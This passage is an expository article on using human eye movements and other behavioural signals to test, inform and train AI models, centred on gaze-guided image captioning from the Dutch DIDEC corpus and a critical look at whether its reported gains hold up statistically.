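# Human behaviour as a training target: whether matching eye movements and other human data captures human cognition

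## How human behaviour is used to test, inform and train AI models

Most AI models learn from things people have made, such as sentences, photographs, labels and computer code. Some researchers also train models on human signals, which are recordings of the behaviour behind those products, including where people look in an image, how long they pause on a word, or which of two options they choose. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers disagree about what a model gains from these signals, particularly whether it comes to work more like a person or only reproduces the recordings.

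Researchers can collect data on human behaviour by having people describe photographs aloud while a camera tracks their eyes. Dutch speakers did this for DIDEC, a collection of 4,604 spoken descriptions of 307 photographs and the speakers' eye movements. Speakers tend to look at an object before they mention it. In *Generating Image Descriptions via Sequential Cross-Modal Alignment Guided by Human Gaze*, Takmaz, Pezzelle and colleagues (2020) used the recordings to build a captioning system guided by gaze.

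An engineer might train a captioning program to give more weight to the parts of a photograph where a person looked while describing it. The program may then write better captions, its weighting of the parts may come to resemble the gaze recording, and it may even start to reach its captions by something like the person's steps. Evidence for one of these outcomes is not necessarily evidence for the others.

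### Basic terms

The human eye takes in fine detail only from a small central part of the visual field, so people inspect a picture in a series of stops, called fixations. The ordered sequence of one person's fixations is a scanpath. A saliency map leaves out the order and shows how much gaze each region received, or how much a model predicts it will receive. To make one, Takmaz and colleagues placed a soft round blob over each fixation, gave longer fixations more weight, added the blobs together and rescaled the result.

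A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on a smaller, specific dataset.

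Many networks also contain a step that engineers call attention. Sugano and Bulling (2016), in *Seeing with Humans*, describe how it works in a captioning network. The network divides the image into a grid of 196 regions and summarises each region i as a list of numbers, aᵢ. Before producing each word it computes a weight αᵢ for every region. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the network passes on the weighted sum

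z = Σ αᵢaᵢ

to the part that chooses the word. A region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. Human attention inspired the name, but the weights come out of ordinary loss reduction, and Sugano and Bulling point out that the builders of earlier captioners had neither designed nor evaluated them to resemble human gaze.

### Human data as a test, an input or a training target

Testing a model against human behaviour does not change the model. *CogGym* (2026) describes a system that gives the same psychology experiments to people and to finished models and compares their answers trial by trial. The system also reruns experiments on new participants and excludes any experiment that proves unreliable, because failing to match a result that people do not reproduce is weak evidence against a model.

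Tests of this sort can show that a model matches human behaviour without having been trained to. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares image networks with 4.7 million judgements of object similarity from 12,340 people. Networks that had learned only to sort pictures into between 2 and 64 broad classes agreed with people better than the other models did, even though they had not been trained on the judgements.

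A model can also receive a human signal as an extra input alongside the image. Sugano and Bulling gave their image-captioning model a gaze value gᵢ for each region and let it learn two sets of attention weights. One set is scaled by gᵢ and the other by 1 − gᵢ, so the network can still use regions where nobody looked. It needs those regions because, in their tests, a network could not fully recognise the type of scene from the fixated regions alone. People rarely look at the background, which helps identify a scene as a kitchen or a beach.

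A model that takes gaze as an input needs gaze data every time it runs. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoided this for robots in *Gaze Prompts*. They recorded the gaze of people steering a robot by remote control and drew a crosshair at the gaze point on the training images. When the robot later works alone, a small second network predicts where an operator would look and supplies the crosshair.

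The remaining use, and the one that raises the hardest questions, makes the human signal a training target. The signal then enters the loss itself:

total loss = task loss + λ × mismatch with the human signal

The task loss measures how badly the model does its job. In *ChartGaze* (2025), which trains a model to interpret charts, it is the error in predicting the next word, and the mismatch is a weighted squared difference between the model's attention map and a map of human gaze. Other studies measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

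D = Σ Gⱼ log(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

where Gⱼ is the share of human gaze on image patch j and Sⱼ is the share of model attention there. D is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere. A patch with half of the gaze adds nothing to the sum if it also has half of the model's attention, but adds about 1.15 if it has only a twentieth.

The number λ (lambda) sets the rate of exchange between the two terms, that is, how much extra task error the training will accept for a closer match. At λ = 0 the human signal has no effect, and at very high values the task hardly counts. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, tried several values on a robot that learned household and hospital chores from human operators. Average success over six tasks was:

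| λ | Average success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.5% |
| 0.001 | 73.5% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% |
| 10 | 38.0% |

The same gaze recordings helped a good deal, made little difference or did serious harm, depending on a weight, λ, that the researchers set by hand. Its value has no meaning outside its own experiment because it depends on the scale of the two losses it balances. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, used λ = 1 for one type of image network and 0.01 for another. The practical advantage of using gaze as a training target is that the model doesn't need gaze data after training. The finished robot in *GazeAct* runs on camera images, instructions and the state of its own joints.

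Zhou and colleagues directly compared the two ways of using human gaze, with the same recordings and the same robot. Across six two-handed tasks, the success rate was 26.3% with plain fine-tuning, 33.3% with gaze as a training target, and 56.0% with gaze as an input. Using gaze as a target made two of the tasks worse, and success at folding a towel fell from 42% to 20%. Part of the input's advantage seems to come from having a fresh cue at every moment. When the researchers removed the crosshair from the bowl-stacking robot after training, its success rate dropped from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% of the robot that had gaze only as a target. The comparison may understate the benefit of gaze as a training target, because Zhou and colleagues kept the λ of an earlier study that had used synthetic gaze, and the *GazeAct* results leave little doubt that a badly chosen λ can spoil the outcome.

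### Task gain, signal match and shared process

A report that human data "improved" a model can mean three things. A task gain means the model does its job better. A signal match means the model's outputs or internal measurements agree more closely with the human signal. A shared process is a stronger claim: the model reaches its output by the same kind of steps as people do, at a stated level of description. The level has to be stated because a network and a brain have different parts but could still both, for example, check for faces first.

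A task gain can come without either of the others. In one *Gaze Prompts* task, the robot caught a rolling ping-pong ball in 14% of 50 attempts. When Zhou and colleagues drew the crosshair where a standard tracking formula predicted the ball would be about half a second later, success rose to 38%. They took the half-second from the timing of the operators' eye and arm movements, but the cue did not otherwise use human gaze data, and the formula does not model human cognition. A crosshair at the predicted human gaze point raised success further, to 52%, but with 50 attempts per cue, the uncertainty ranges of the two cues overlap.

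A high score for predicting where people look is weak evidence that a model contains a correct idea of how they choose where to look. *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction* (Kümmerer and Bethge, 2021) scores models on how well they predict a viewer's next fixation. Its measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks the place where the person looked above a randomly chosen place, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People tend to look at the middle of pictures, and a "centre bias" model that receives no image and makes the same prediction for every picture scored 0.80 on a standard set of 1,003 photographs. The well-known model of Itti and Koch, which draws on the neuroscience of vision, scored 0.55 in its purely spatial form.

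Modern networks do far better than the centre bias. In *Raising the Ceiling*, Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026) report that the best model scores 89.4% AUC on a benchmark of 300 photographs. They estimate the ceiling at 90.5%, based on how well other people's fixations, supplemented by general gaze patterns, predict a new viewer's fixations. The ceiling is below 100% because people differ in where they look.

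A model's attention can also become more like human attention without any effect on its task performance. Knights fine-tuned an image classifier on maps of human attention, and its internal attention moved closer to the human maps on all five measures. Its accuracy at naming objects did not change, and the results were 222 times more probable assuming no change than assuming a change. In other work, the two have risen together. *Gaze-VLM* (2025), which uses first-person video, reports that the share of the model's ten most attended patches that fell within human gaze rose from 42% to 68%, and that task performance improved. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) instead measures the share of gaze that falls inside the ten most attended patches, and reports a rise from 19% to 51%. These closer matches confirm that the training worked as intended, but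 they are weak evidence for anything further because the loss rewarded them directly.

Kümmerer and Bethge showed by simulation that a model can share the process that produces viewers' scanpaths and still match them less well than a wrong model. Their simulated viewers cycle through four objects in a fixed order but occasionally jump to a random one. They compared these viewers' scanpaths with those from several models, using two popular measures of similarity. In the most extreme condition, the correct model scored 7–8% worse than a model that never jumps. Two viewers who jump at random do so at different moments, so their scanpaths diverge, while a model that always produces the regular cycle stays fairly close to everybody. Kümmerer and Bethge avoid this problem by scoring the probability that a model assigns to each next fixation, given the fixations before it. On average, no model can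 then score better than the process that generated the data, though a different mechanism that gave the same probabilities would score equally well.

### The dispute

The case for training on human signals is that ordinary training data leaves out information about how people think. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, distinguish brain activity X, the text and images Y that models usually train on, and other behaviour Z, such as eye movements or thinking aloud. X causes both Y and Z. A model trained on Y alone can produce the right sentences through processes very different from human ones, and then fail in ways that people find hard to predict. Adding Z should narrow down what X was like if Z carries information that Y lacks. For example, eye-tracking can reveal which options a person considered before choosing, while the choice itself reveals only the option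 they picked.

Mineault and colleagues cite results in mathematics, where rewarding a model for correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers has improved its reasoning. The parallel is loose because a fixation, unlike a line of algebra, can't be right or wrong, and they accept that nobody knows the correct steps for most tasks. They say that whether such training helps is an empirical question, and propose collecting about 500 hours of data to test it before anyone pays to collect more.

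Sceptics reply that a model trained to match a human signal has only learned to do well on one more measure. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Not Even Wrong* about Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, which they see as a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". They argue that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall as time passes, yet a large network could learn to reproduce data with that pattern as readily as real data. Its success with real data therefore tells us little about the mind that produced them. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, adds to the worry.

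Some people who build such models concede much of this. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) states that even accurate predictions of choices do not explain the processes behind them. It leaves open whether fine-tuning makes a network's internal workings more like those of humans, and notes that networks trained on behaviour have in some cases recovered known structures of memory. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) draws a parallel with Ptolemy's astronomy, which accurately predicted the motions of the planets from a false model of the heavens.

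The two camps are partly arguing about different claims. A robot could work better after training on gaze even if psychologists learned nothing about its operators from it, so better performance would not answer Orr and colleagues' complaint. The camps do disagree about whether training on a human signal changes how a model works or only its visible behaviour. Knights addresses this question. Before fine-tuning, the classifier's attention leaned slightly towards large objects, whereas people favour small ones. Afterwards it leaned towards small ones too, though less than people do. The loss did not include object size, and Knights argues that such a reversal is hard to explain as superficial copying.

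The argument is weaker than it looks. The human maps already contained the preference for small objects, so a model that copied them well enough would acquire it regardless of how it processed images internally. Also, the task term in the loss penalised the classifier for any change in its final internal summary of the image, which it uses to name the object.

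## What eye movements reveal about thinking, and what they leave out

Researchers who train a model on gaze to make it think more like a person assume that gaze shows what people are thinking about. Takmaz (2024), in *Visual and Linguistic Processes in Deep Neural Networks*, sets out this assumption in two steps: gaze reflects visual attention, and researchers treat it as a proxy for the underlying cognitive processes. Both steps hold often enough to make gaze useful, but both fail in known ways.

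### From gaze to attention

According to *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements*, people move their eyes three or four times a second and take in visual information only during the fixations in between. They see sharply only near each fixation, so where they look limits what they can make out and remember.

Guy Buswell, an American educational psychologist, recorded the eye movements of 200 people looking at pictures. In 1935 he wrote that his study assumed the centre of fixation was the centre of attention. Wade (2020), in *Looking at Buswell's pictures*, contrasts this with a 1902 warning from George Stratton, who had photographed people's eyes as they followed the outlines of simple shapes. Their eyes jumped irregularly from point to point, although the movement felt smooth to them. Stratton attributed this mismatch to people confusing the point they attend to with the point they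 fixate.

People can also shift their attention without moving their eyes. Someone at a restaurant can look at a friend's face while attending to the couple at the next table, and an eye tracker would record only the gaze on the friend. Some understanding even comes before the first eye movement, so a viewer may already know that a photograph shows a street market. *Describing Images Fast and Slow* (Takmaz, Pezzelle and Fernández, 2024) cites evidence that 100 milliseconds can be enough to grasp the gist of an image, whereas the fixations in Buswell's records lasted about 300 milliseconds on average.

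### From attention to thought

What people look at depends on what they are trying to find out. Buswell showed one viewer a picture of the Chicago Tribune Tower, first without instructions, and then asked the viewer to find a person looking out of a window. The fixations changed in both place and length. Three decades later, the Russian researcher Alfred Yarbus showed one person the same painting seven times, with a different question each time, and again the pattern changed. Later work has confirmed the effect on where people look, though *The Changing Landscape* cites a replication in which fixation lengths stayed the same across tasks.

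Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated Yarbus's experiment with 144 people. The painting shows a man returning unexpectedly to his family from exile. People looked mostly at the children when asked what the family had been doing before he arrived, and mostly at him when asked how long he had been away. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the painting may have contributed to the differences, but it probably doesn't explain why people looked at the figures most relevant to each question.

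Gaze also shifts with a scene's meaning, even when its appearance barely changes. *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (Wen, Skaza and colleagues, 2026) used 18 pairs of images that look alike but show different events. The human fixation maps for the two images in a pair had a median correlation of only 0.25. Maps from four existing prediction models had median correlations between 0.76 and 0.95, so the models predicted much the same gaze for both images.

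These findings support the idea that what people are thinking affects where they look. A model trained on gaze would have to work in the opposite direction and infer thought from gaze, as do researchers who try to identify a viewer's task from a recording of their eye movements. *Cognitive strategies revealed by clustering eye movement transitions* calls this the inverse Yarbus problem. *Task-dependence in scene perception* reports that two teams tried it on the same dataset, and one failed while the other succeeded. Fačevicová and colleagues could identify the task more often than chance.

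The difficulty arises partly because people can look at the same thing for different purposes. In the experiment with 144 people, those judging ages, memorising clothes or estimating how long the man had been away all looked at the people and hardly at the furniture. The analysis treated each adult as a single region. Separating faces from clothes might distinguish some of these tasks, but not two questions about the same face, such as how old the mother is and how surprised she looks. A model rewarded for giving weight to her face would learn where people looked, but not which question they were trying to answer.

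### Looking while describing

For *DIDEC* (2018), van Miltenburg, Kádár and colleagues collected the Dutch corpus of that name. Forty-five students each described about 102 photographs aloud, taking as long as they liked, while a device tracked their eyes. Each of the 307 photographs has 14 to 16 descriptions. Another 48 students looked at the same photographs with no task, for three seconds per photograph.

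The recordings sometimes show speakers changing their minds. One speaker began by saying that a group of people was eating, then looked at the menu on the table and corrected herself, saying that they were sitting in a restaurant and about to order. Another speaker said "man" and changed it to "shepherd". A fixation on the man is consistent with either word, although "shepherd" depends on an inference from the sheep around him.

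Having to describe a picture made people's gaze more alike. For 300 of the 307 images, the describers' gaze maps resembled one another more than they resembled the free viewers' maps. The free viewers' maps were more like one another than like the describers' maps for only 116 images. Some of this difference could come from viewing time, since the describers usually looked for longer and a map built from more fixations is less noisy.

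*Human Attention in Image Captioning* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019) partly separates the two explanations. Five people described 1,000 images, taking an average of 6.79 seconds per image, and the researchers compared their gaze with older recordings of other people viewing the same images freely for three seconds. Free viewers stayed closer to the middle of the picture, while describers ranged more widely over the full period. Describers still agreed with one another slightly more, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.81 for free viewers. Their AUC was 0.84 for the first three seconds alone, so the longer viewing time does not explain the difference.

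The describers had fixated 96% of the objects they mentioned, but only 44% of all the objects they fixated came up in their descriptions. Viewing time helps distinguish the objects they described from the others, since they looked at the former for 1.68 seconds on average and the latter for 0.52 seconds.

Such links can come from the scene rather than the individual speaker. *Exploring the role of gaze behavior and object detection in scene understanding* reports a clear relationship between fixated and described objects even when different groups of people did the looking and the describing. A dog in the middle of an empty room, for example, will attract most people's eyes and appear in most people's descriptions.

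### Similar scanpaths and similar sentences

A stricter test compares different people looking at the same picture. If gaze reflects how an individual thinks about a scene, two speakers who look at it in similar ways should describe it in similar words. Takmaz and colleagues (2020) tested this on DIDEC. They turned each scanpath into a list of objects, such as cat, person, cat, table. For each image, they measured how similar the scanpaths and the sentences were in each of the 105 pairs formed by 15 speakers, then calculated whether pairs with more similar scanpaths also had more similar sentences. The correlation was positive and statistically significant for 81 of the 307 images (26%).

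They then shuffled the sentences and scanpaths within each image, pairing one speaker's words with another's eye movements, and repeated the analysis three times. On average, 52.3 images, or 17%, still showed a significant correlation.

At the usual 5% threshold, chance should produce about 15 such images. The number is probably much higher because the 105 pairs are not independent. Each speaker belongs to 14 of them, so if an unusual scanpath happens to be paired with an unusual sentence, 14 pairs shift together. The original analysis has the same weakness. The shuffled version is the right comparison because it keeps the photographs, the sentences, the scanpaths and the faulty test, and changes only which sentence goes with which scanpath. Pairing each scanpath with the same speaker's sentence therefore accounts for about 29 additional images, or 9 percentage points.

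Even this may overstate how closely what people look at matches what they say. People who talk for longer also look for longer, and the measure of sentence distance adds something for every word, so similar lengths could produce some of the correlations. But with only 15 speakers, the test could easily miss a real link in a single image. Takmaz and colleagues also ran a version that ignored the order of objects and words, which found a link in 73 images, compared with 81 when order counted. They take the difference as a sign that order matters, but they shuffled the data only for the version with order, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to chance.

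### How much speakers differ

Takmaz and colleagues (2024) returned to the same corpus to measure how much speakers vary. Speakers waited 3.42 seconds on average before their first word. The researchers compared each speaker's wait with the average wait of the others who described the same image, and the mean gap was 1.625 seconds, nearly half the average wait. The roughly 15 speakers who described each image also began with an average of 6.45 different nouns between them.

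Images on which people's gaze varied more also tended to have longer waits (a correlation of 0.455), more varied descriptions (0.485) and more varied first nouns (0.350). The correlation with waits needs some caution because the measure of gaze variation adds up a difference for every fixation. A longer wait leaves time for more fixations, so the two would tend to rise together anyway.

Takmaz and colleagues then examined whether standard image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use, contain information about this variation. They tested CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and ViT, which learned to recognise objects. For each new image they took a weighted average of the human values for 277 other images, giving more weight to those the encoder represented as similar. They correlated these predictions with the true values for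 30 images at a time, and averaged the result over 50 random divisions of the data:

| Predicted for each image | CLIP | ViT | Untrained CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in gaze | 0.404 | 0.380 | 0.011 |
| Variation in descriptions | 0.338 | 0.314 | 0.047 |
| Average wait before speaking | 0.298 | 0.243 | 0.035 |

For gaze, CLIP's correlation was even higher, at 0.469, when the prediction came from the single most similar image. The trained encoders contain some relevant information, since the untrained network scored close to zero. But correlation measures only whether the ranking is right. CLIP's predicted waits ranged from 3.37 to 3.50 seconds, while the true averages ranged from 1.69 to 7.07, and its average error of 0.82 seconds was the same as the untrained network's.

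Takmaz and colleagues conclude that the encoders don't capture what makes a picture complex for people, and that training on human signals could correct this. Unreliable human values would also produce low numbers, and the researchers accept that a different pool of speakers might have produced different values.

### Personal habits of looking

Some differences in gaze between people are stable. Kollenda, Reher and de Haas (2025), in *Individual gaze predicts individual scene descriptions*, had 30 people look at 100 scenes for three seconds each and describe each one afterwards. Across all scenes, pairs of people with more similar gaze gave more similar descriptions (a correlation of 0.33). The link was stronger for nouns (0.42) and absent for verbs and adjectives. This makes sense if a fixation picks out a thing but reveals little about what the thing is doing or what it is like.

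The researchers also tried to match each person's gaze on half of the scenes to their descriptions of the other half. Given one person's gaze, they chose between two people's descriptions, using how much each person differed from everyone else. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some people spent more than four times as much of their viewing time on written text as others did, and those who looked at text more also mentioned it more (a correlation of 0.78). These results do not show that gaze caused the descriptions, since a person interested in signs might both look at them and talk about them. Most of the participants were female German students, so people in a broader sample might differ more from one another.

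Haskins, Packard and Robertson (2026), in *Conceptual priorities shape individual gaze patterns during naturalistic visual attention*, also found personal gaze habits when 61 people explored 100 scenes that surrounded them in virtual reality. The researchers predicted gaze from the position, appearance and meaning of each part of a scene. A model fitted to one person predicted that person's gaze in new scenes better than models fitted to other people did. The advantage was consistent but small. After the researchers removed what the group had in common, the correlations were 0.04 for a person's own model and 0.03 for other people's.

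### What an averaged map removes

Many training methods combine the gaze of several people into one saliency map. Suppose one viewer gives 80% of her gaze to a face and 20% to a sign, and another does the reverse. Their average is an even split, which describes neither viewer. Buswell had already noticed that his combined plots were more spread out than individual records because people have different interests.

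Training on each person's map separately does not solve the problem by itself. If Gᵢⱼ is the share of person i's gaze on region j, and Sⱼ is the model's share, the total mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler measure is

Σᵢ Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ log(Gᵢⱼ / Sⱼ)

and it is lowest when each Sⱼ equals the average of Gᵢⱼ over all the people. In the example, the even split has a mismatch of 0.19 with each viewer. A model that copied the first viewer exactly would have a mismatch of 0 with her and 0.83 with the other, or 0.42 on average. The loss therefore pushes the model towards the even split unless it also receives information about who is looking.

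A saliency map also discards order and timing. A viewer who looks from the shepherd to the sheep and one who looks from the sheep to the shepherd can produce identical maps, as can a speaker who starts at once and one who hesitates for seven seconds. This loss may explain why van Miltenburg and colleagues found no correlation in DIDEC between the similarity of people's gaze maps for an image and the similarity of their descriptions. The 2024 study, which compared ordered sequences of fixated regions, did find a correlation, but it also measured the descriptions differently, so order may not be the whole explanation. To preserve the order of each speaker's gaze, Takmaz and colleagues in 2020 gave their captioning models a separate map for each word of each description, made from the fixations just before that word.

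Averaging does have the advantage of cancelling out chance variation in gaze. Haskins and colleagues' full model reached a correlation of 0.38 with the group's average gaze but only 0.22 with the gaze of individuals, even when they fitted it to each person. An average may be a good target for a captioning system that should mention what most people find important, but it is a poor target for a model of how someone arrives at a description, because nobody's eyes followed the average.

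### Why model attention is not the counterpart of gaze

Human gaze and a network's attention weights can both be drawn as bright patches on a photograph, which makes them look more comparable than they are. He and colleagues compared the two using a captioning network that had not been trained on gaze. They scored each map by how far its values at the points people fixated rose above the map's average, in standard deviations. The network's attention scored 1.13 against the gaze of people describing the images. A saliency model trained only on the gaze of people looking at images freely, without describing them, scored 1.62. The network also did not write better captions for images on which its attention was more human. Caption quality had a correlation of 0.01 with how well the network's attention matched people's gaze in location, and −0.05 with how well it matched in timing.

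These figures come from one older design, but there are general reasons to expect a mismatch. A person has to move the eyes to see each part of a picture sharply. The network receives every region in equal detail from the start, and its summary of one region can include information from the surroundings, so a low weight on a region does not mean the network did not use information from it. The timing also differs, because the captioning network computes only one set of weights for each word. A speaker who waits 3.42 seconds and moves the eyes three or four times a second makes ten or more fixations before the first word, and the network has no corresponding steps.

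A model's captions can nevertheless follow human gaze. In *Paying Attention to Descriptions Generated by Image Captioning Models*, Tavakoli, Shetty and colleagues (2017) found that four captioning systems, like people, tended to mention near the start of a sentence the objects that people looked at most. The systems had learned this from human captions, which evidently carry some of the same information as gaze.

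He and colleagues also built a captioning network that attends only to places where a separate model predicts that people will look. They scored its captions using CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions. On a standard set of photographs, the ordinary network scored 0.81, while the new one scored 0.889 with predictions learned from free viewing and 0.907 with predictions learned from people describing images. The first increase could be partly due to other changes in the network's design. The second is small considering how much the task changes gaze, and it may not be entirely due to the task, because the two sets of predictions came from different collections of images.

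## An image captioning system guided by speakers' eye movements

In November 2020, Takmaz and colleagues presented a captioning system they had built from the DIDEC recordings. They wanted more than accurate captions. *Machines that gaze at landscapes* (Proff, 2021) quotes Raquel Fernández, who led the research group: "We rather try to reproduce the process by which humans describe images". The group compared four versions of one network, which differed mainly in the gaze data they received.

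### An earlier system with one gaze map per image

Sugano and Bulling had added gaze to a captioning network four years earlier. Their gaze data came from online participants who explored photographs freely with a computer mouse, as a substitute for eye tracking. These people were not describing anything, and the network received a single map per photograph. Sugano and Bulling tested four versions on 2,500 photographs and scored the captions with CIDEr, the measure of overlap with human captions, which gives rare word sequences more weight:

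| Guide for the network's attention | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| No gaze | 0.626 |
| Gaze, with weights for fixated regions only | 0.613 |
| Computed saliency, with separate weights for salient and other regions | 0.623 |
| Gaze, with separate weights for fixated and other regions | 0.638 |

Adding gaze data raised the score by 0.012, and only when the network could also attend freely to places where nobody had looked. A saliency map computed from the photograph alone did not help, which suggests that the gaze data contained useful information that the map lacked. But Sugano and Bulling trained each version only once, from the same random starting point, so the variation in scores between training runs is unknown.

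The gain came partly from small objects, such as kites, knives and fire hydrants. The network got worse at some words for backgrounds and circumstances, including "runway", "fireplace" and "night".

### From eye movements to a caption

Takmaz and colleagues used the gaze of individual speakers, recorded while they were speaking, and kept the order in which they looked at things. They started from a captioning network that Anderson and colleagues published in 2018, then among the best available. In this network, an object detector picks out the regions of a photograph that seem to contain objects and summarises each as a list of numbers. Two recurrent networks then write the caption. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a list of numbers that depends on the earlier steps. The first recurrent network takes in the previous word and the average of all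 the object summaries, and its output determines how much weight each summary gets. The second takes in the weighted sum of the summaries and chooses the next word.

In the original design, the average of the object summaries stays the same from the first word to the last. Takmaz and colleagues replaced it with gaze information that changes at every word. Suppose a speaker says "een persoon die een pizza aan het eten is" ("a person who is eating a pizza"). The procedure for the word "pizza" is:

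1. Speech-recognition software compares the recording with its transcript and finds when each word begins.
2. The researchers collect the speaker's fixations between the preceding word, "een", and the start of "pizza".
3. They turn these fixations into a saliency map with values from 0 to 1, and multiply the colours of each pixel by its value. The places the speaker looked at stay visible and the rest of the photograph goes dark.
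4. An image-recognition network called ResNet-101 converts this masked photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers.
5. The captioning network receives that list, in place of the average, when it chooses the corresponding word.

The first word is a special case because its map combines all the fixations made before the speaker started to talk, often ten or more. The system therefore discards the order of these fixations, which the speaker made while probably doing much of the planning.

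The network can use the summaries of all the detected objects when it produces each word, and the masked photograph only influences how it weights them. Proff's description of the network as seeing only the part of the image that the speaker was fixating is therefore inaccurate.

### Gaze as an input, the caption as the target

Training did not reward the network for matching anyone's gaze. The loss was the usual one for captioning,

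loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | earlier words, image, gaze)

where wₜ is the speaker's word number t and p is the probability that the network gives it. Gaze appears only among the things the network may use to predict the word. The training target is the human description, as it is for a captioning network that never receives gaze data.

Like other models that take gaze as an input, the system needs an eye-tracking recording for every new photograph, which Takmaz counts as a weakness in a 2024 dissertation. The maps are also matched to the speaker's words, so the fifth map shows what the speaker looked at before saying the fifth word, whatever the network has written by then. If the speaker began with two "uh"s and the network did not, the maps would run two words behind the caption.

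### The four versions

The versions differ in what the first recurrent network receives alongside the previous word:

| Version | Input | Changes from word to word | Differs between speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | Average of the object summaries | No | No |
| Averaged gaze | Photograph masked with all speakers' gaze combined | No | No |
| Sequential gaze | Photograph masked with one speaker's gaze before each word | Yes | Yes |
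| Sequential gaze with its own recurrent network | The same masked photographs, after an additional recurrent network has processed them | Yes | Yes |

The system includes the additional network because people do not always name the thing they have just looked at. The network's output depends on the earlier masked photographs as well as the current one, so an object the speaker fixated early on can still affect a word near the end.

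Takmaz and colleagues trained on 247 photographs with 3,658 descriptions, used 30 photographs to decide when to stop training, and tested on another 30, with 446 descriptions. This is very little data for a captioning network, so they first trained the version without gaze on about 118,000 photographs with machine-translated Dutch captions, and started all four versions from the result. That first stage raised the CIDEr score of the no-gaze version on the 30 validation photographs from 40.81 to 61.50. (They multiply CIDEr by 100, so Sugano and Bulling's 0.626 would be 62.6 on their scale.)

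### A measure of meaning and word order

CIDEr gives no credit for synonyms and takes no account of where in a sentence a phrase comes. Takmaz and colleagues wanted to compare both meaning and order, and devised a measure called Semantic and Sequential Distance, or SSD. For each word in the generated caption, SSD takes the word in the human description that is closest in meaning and adds up two costs:

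cost = distance in meaning + |i − j| / n

Here i and j are the positions of the two words, and n is the length of the longer sentence. The distance in meaning comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program derives from which words appear near each other in a large collection of Dutch text.

In their example, the second word of the generated caption is "lovely". Its closest match in the nine-word human description is "nice", the sixth word. The two words differ by 0.33 in meaning and by |2 − 6|/9, or about 0.44, in position, for a total distance of 0.77. One sum adds the distances for every word in the caption. A second sum adds the distances for every word in the human description, each matched to a word in the caption. SSD is the average of the two sums, and a lower value means a closer match.

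SSD grows with length because it adds up the distances for each word without dividing by the number of words. Takmaz and colleagues compare the caption "een dubbeldekker bus" ("a double-decker bus") with an 18-word description of a bus on line 43. The distances total 0.43 for the caption's three words and 16.81 for the description's words, and the SSD is the average of these totals, 8.62. The networks' captions averaged about eight words and the speakers' descriptions 12.3, so much of every score probably reflects what the speakers mentioned and the network left out.

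### Whether gaze improved the captions

Takmaz and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points. They chose the best stage of training once by SSD and once by CIDEr, and report the average score on the test photographs with the standard deviation across the five runs in brackets:

| Version | SSD (lower is better) | CIDEr (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 5.86 (0.25) | 52.45 (3.43) |
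| Averaged gaze | 5.93 (0.10) | 55.74 (3.74) |
| Sequential gaze | 5.82 (0.03) | 53.59 (2.03) |
| Sequential gaze with its own recurrent network | 5.81 (0.15) | 52.94 (2.27) |

They conclude that gaze improves the captions, since the best version with gaze beats the version without gaze on both measures. They also argue that sequential gaze captures how looking and speaking unfold together, since both sequential versions have a lower SSD than the version with averaged gaze.

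The differences are too small to support a strong conclusion. The best gaze version leads by 0.05 on SSD. A single mismatch between "lovely" and "nice" adds about 0.39 to a caption's SSD (half of 0.77, because SSD averages two sums), so the lead is about an eighth of one such mismatch per caption. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.13, more than twice the difference. The CIDEr lead of 3.29 is larger relative to its standard error of about 2.3, but by the usual convention, a difference based on so few runs should be well over two standard errors before anyone relies on it.

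The one borderline result is sequential gaze's 0.11 advantage over averaged gaze on SSD, about 2.4 standard errors. Four versions and two measures allow twelve pairwise comparisons, so one such result is not surprising.

Takmaz and colleagues also point to the best single run, an SSD of 5.70 from the version with the additional recurrent network. The best runs of the other two gaze versions scored 5.79 and 5.80. They do not report the best score without gaze, but five scores with a mean of 5.86 and a standard deviation of 0.25 must include one of about 5.75 or lower. At least one run without gaze was therefore better than every run with averaged gaze or plain sequential gaze.

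The advantage on CIDEr also depends on how the researchers chose when to stop training. When they chose by SSD, the no-gaze version scored 55.04 on CIDEr and the averaged-gaze version scored 53.39, the reverse of the order in the table. They warn against ranking the versions on a measure they did not use to decide when to stop, but a real three-point advantage should not disappear when the stopping measure changes.

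Apart from noise, two features of the design make the results hard to attribute to gaze. First, the no-gaze version receives an average of object summaries, while the gaze versions receive ResNet-101's summary of a masked photograph. Testing a version that received ResNet-101's summary of the unmasked photograph would have separated the effect of gaze from that of the kind of summary. The switch to a new kind of summary might have held the gaze versions back, because they had learned to caption from the object averages and had only 3,658 descriptions with which to adjust. Second, the version with the additional recurrent network is larger, with 100 million parameters against 85 million for the others.

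Gaze may still be useful for captioning. With five runs and this much variation, an improvement of less than about five CIDEr points would have been hard to detect. The standard deviations also omit the uncertainty from testing on only 30 photographs.

### Varied gaze and varied captions

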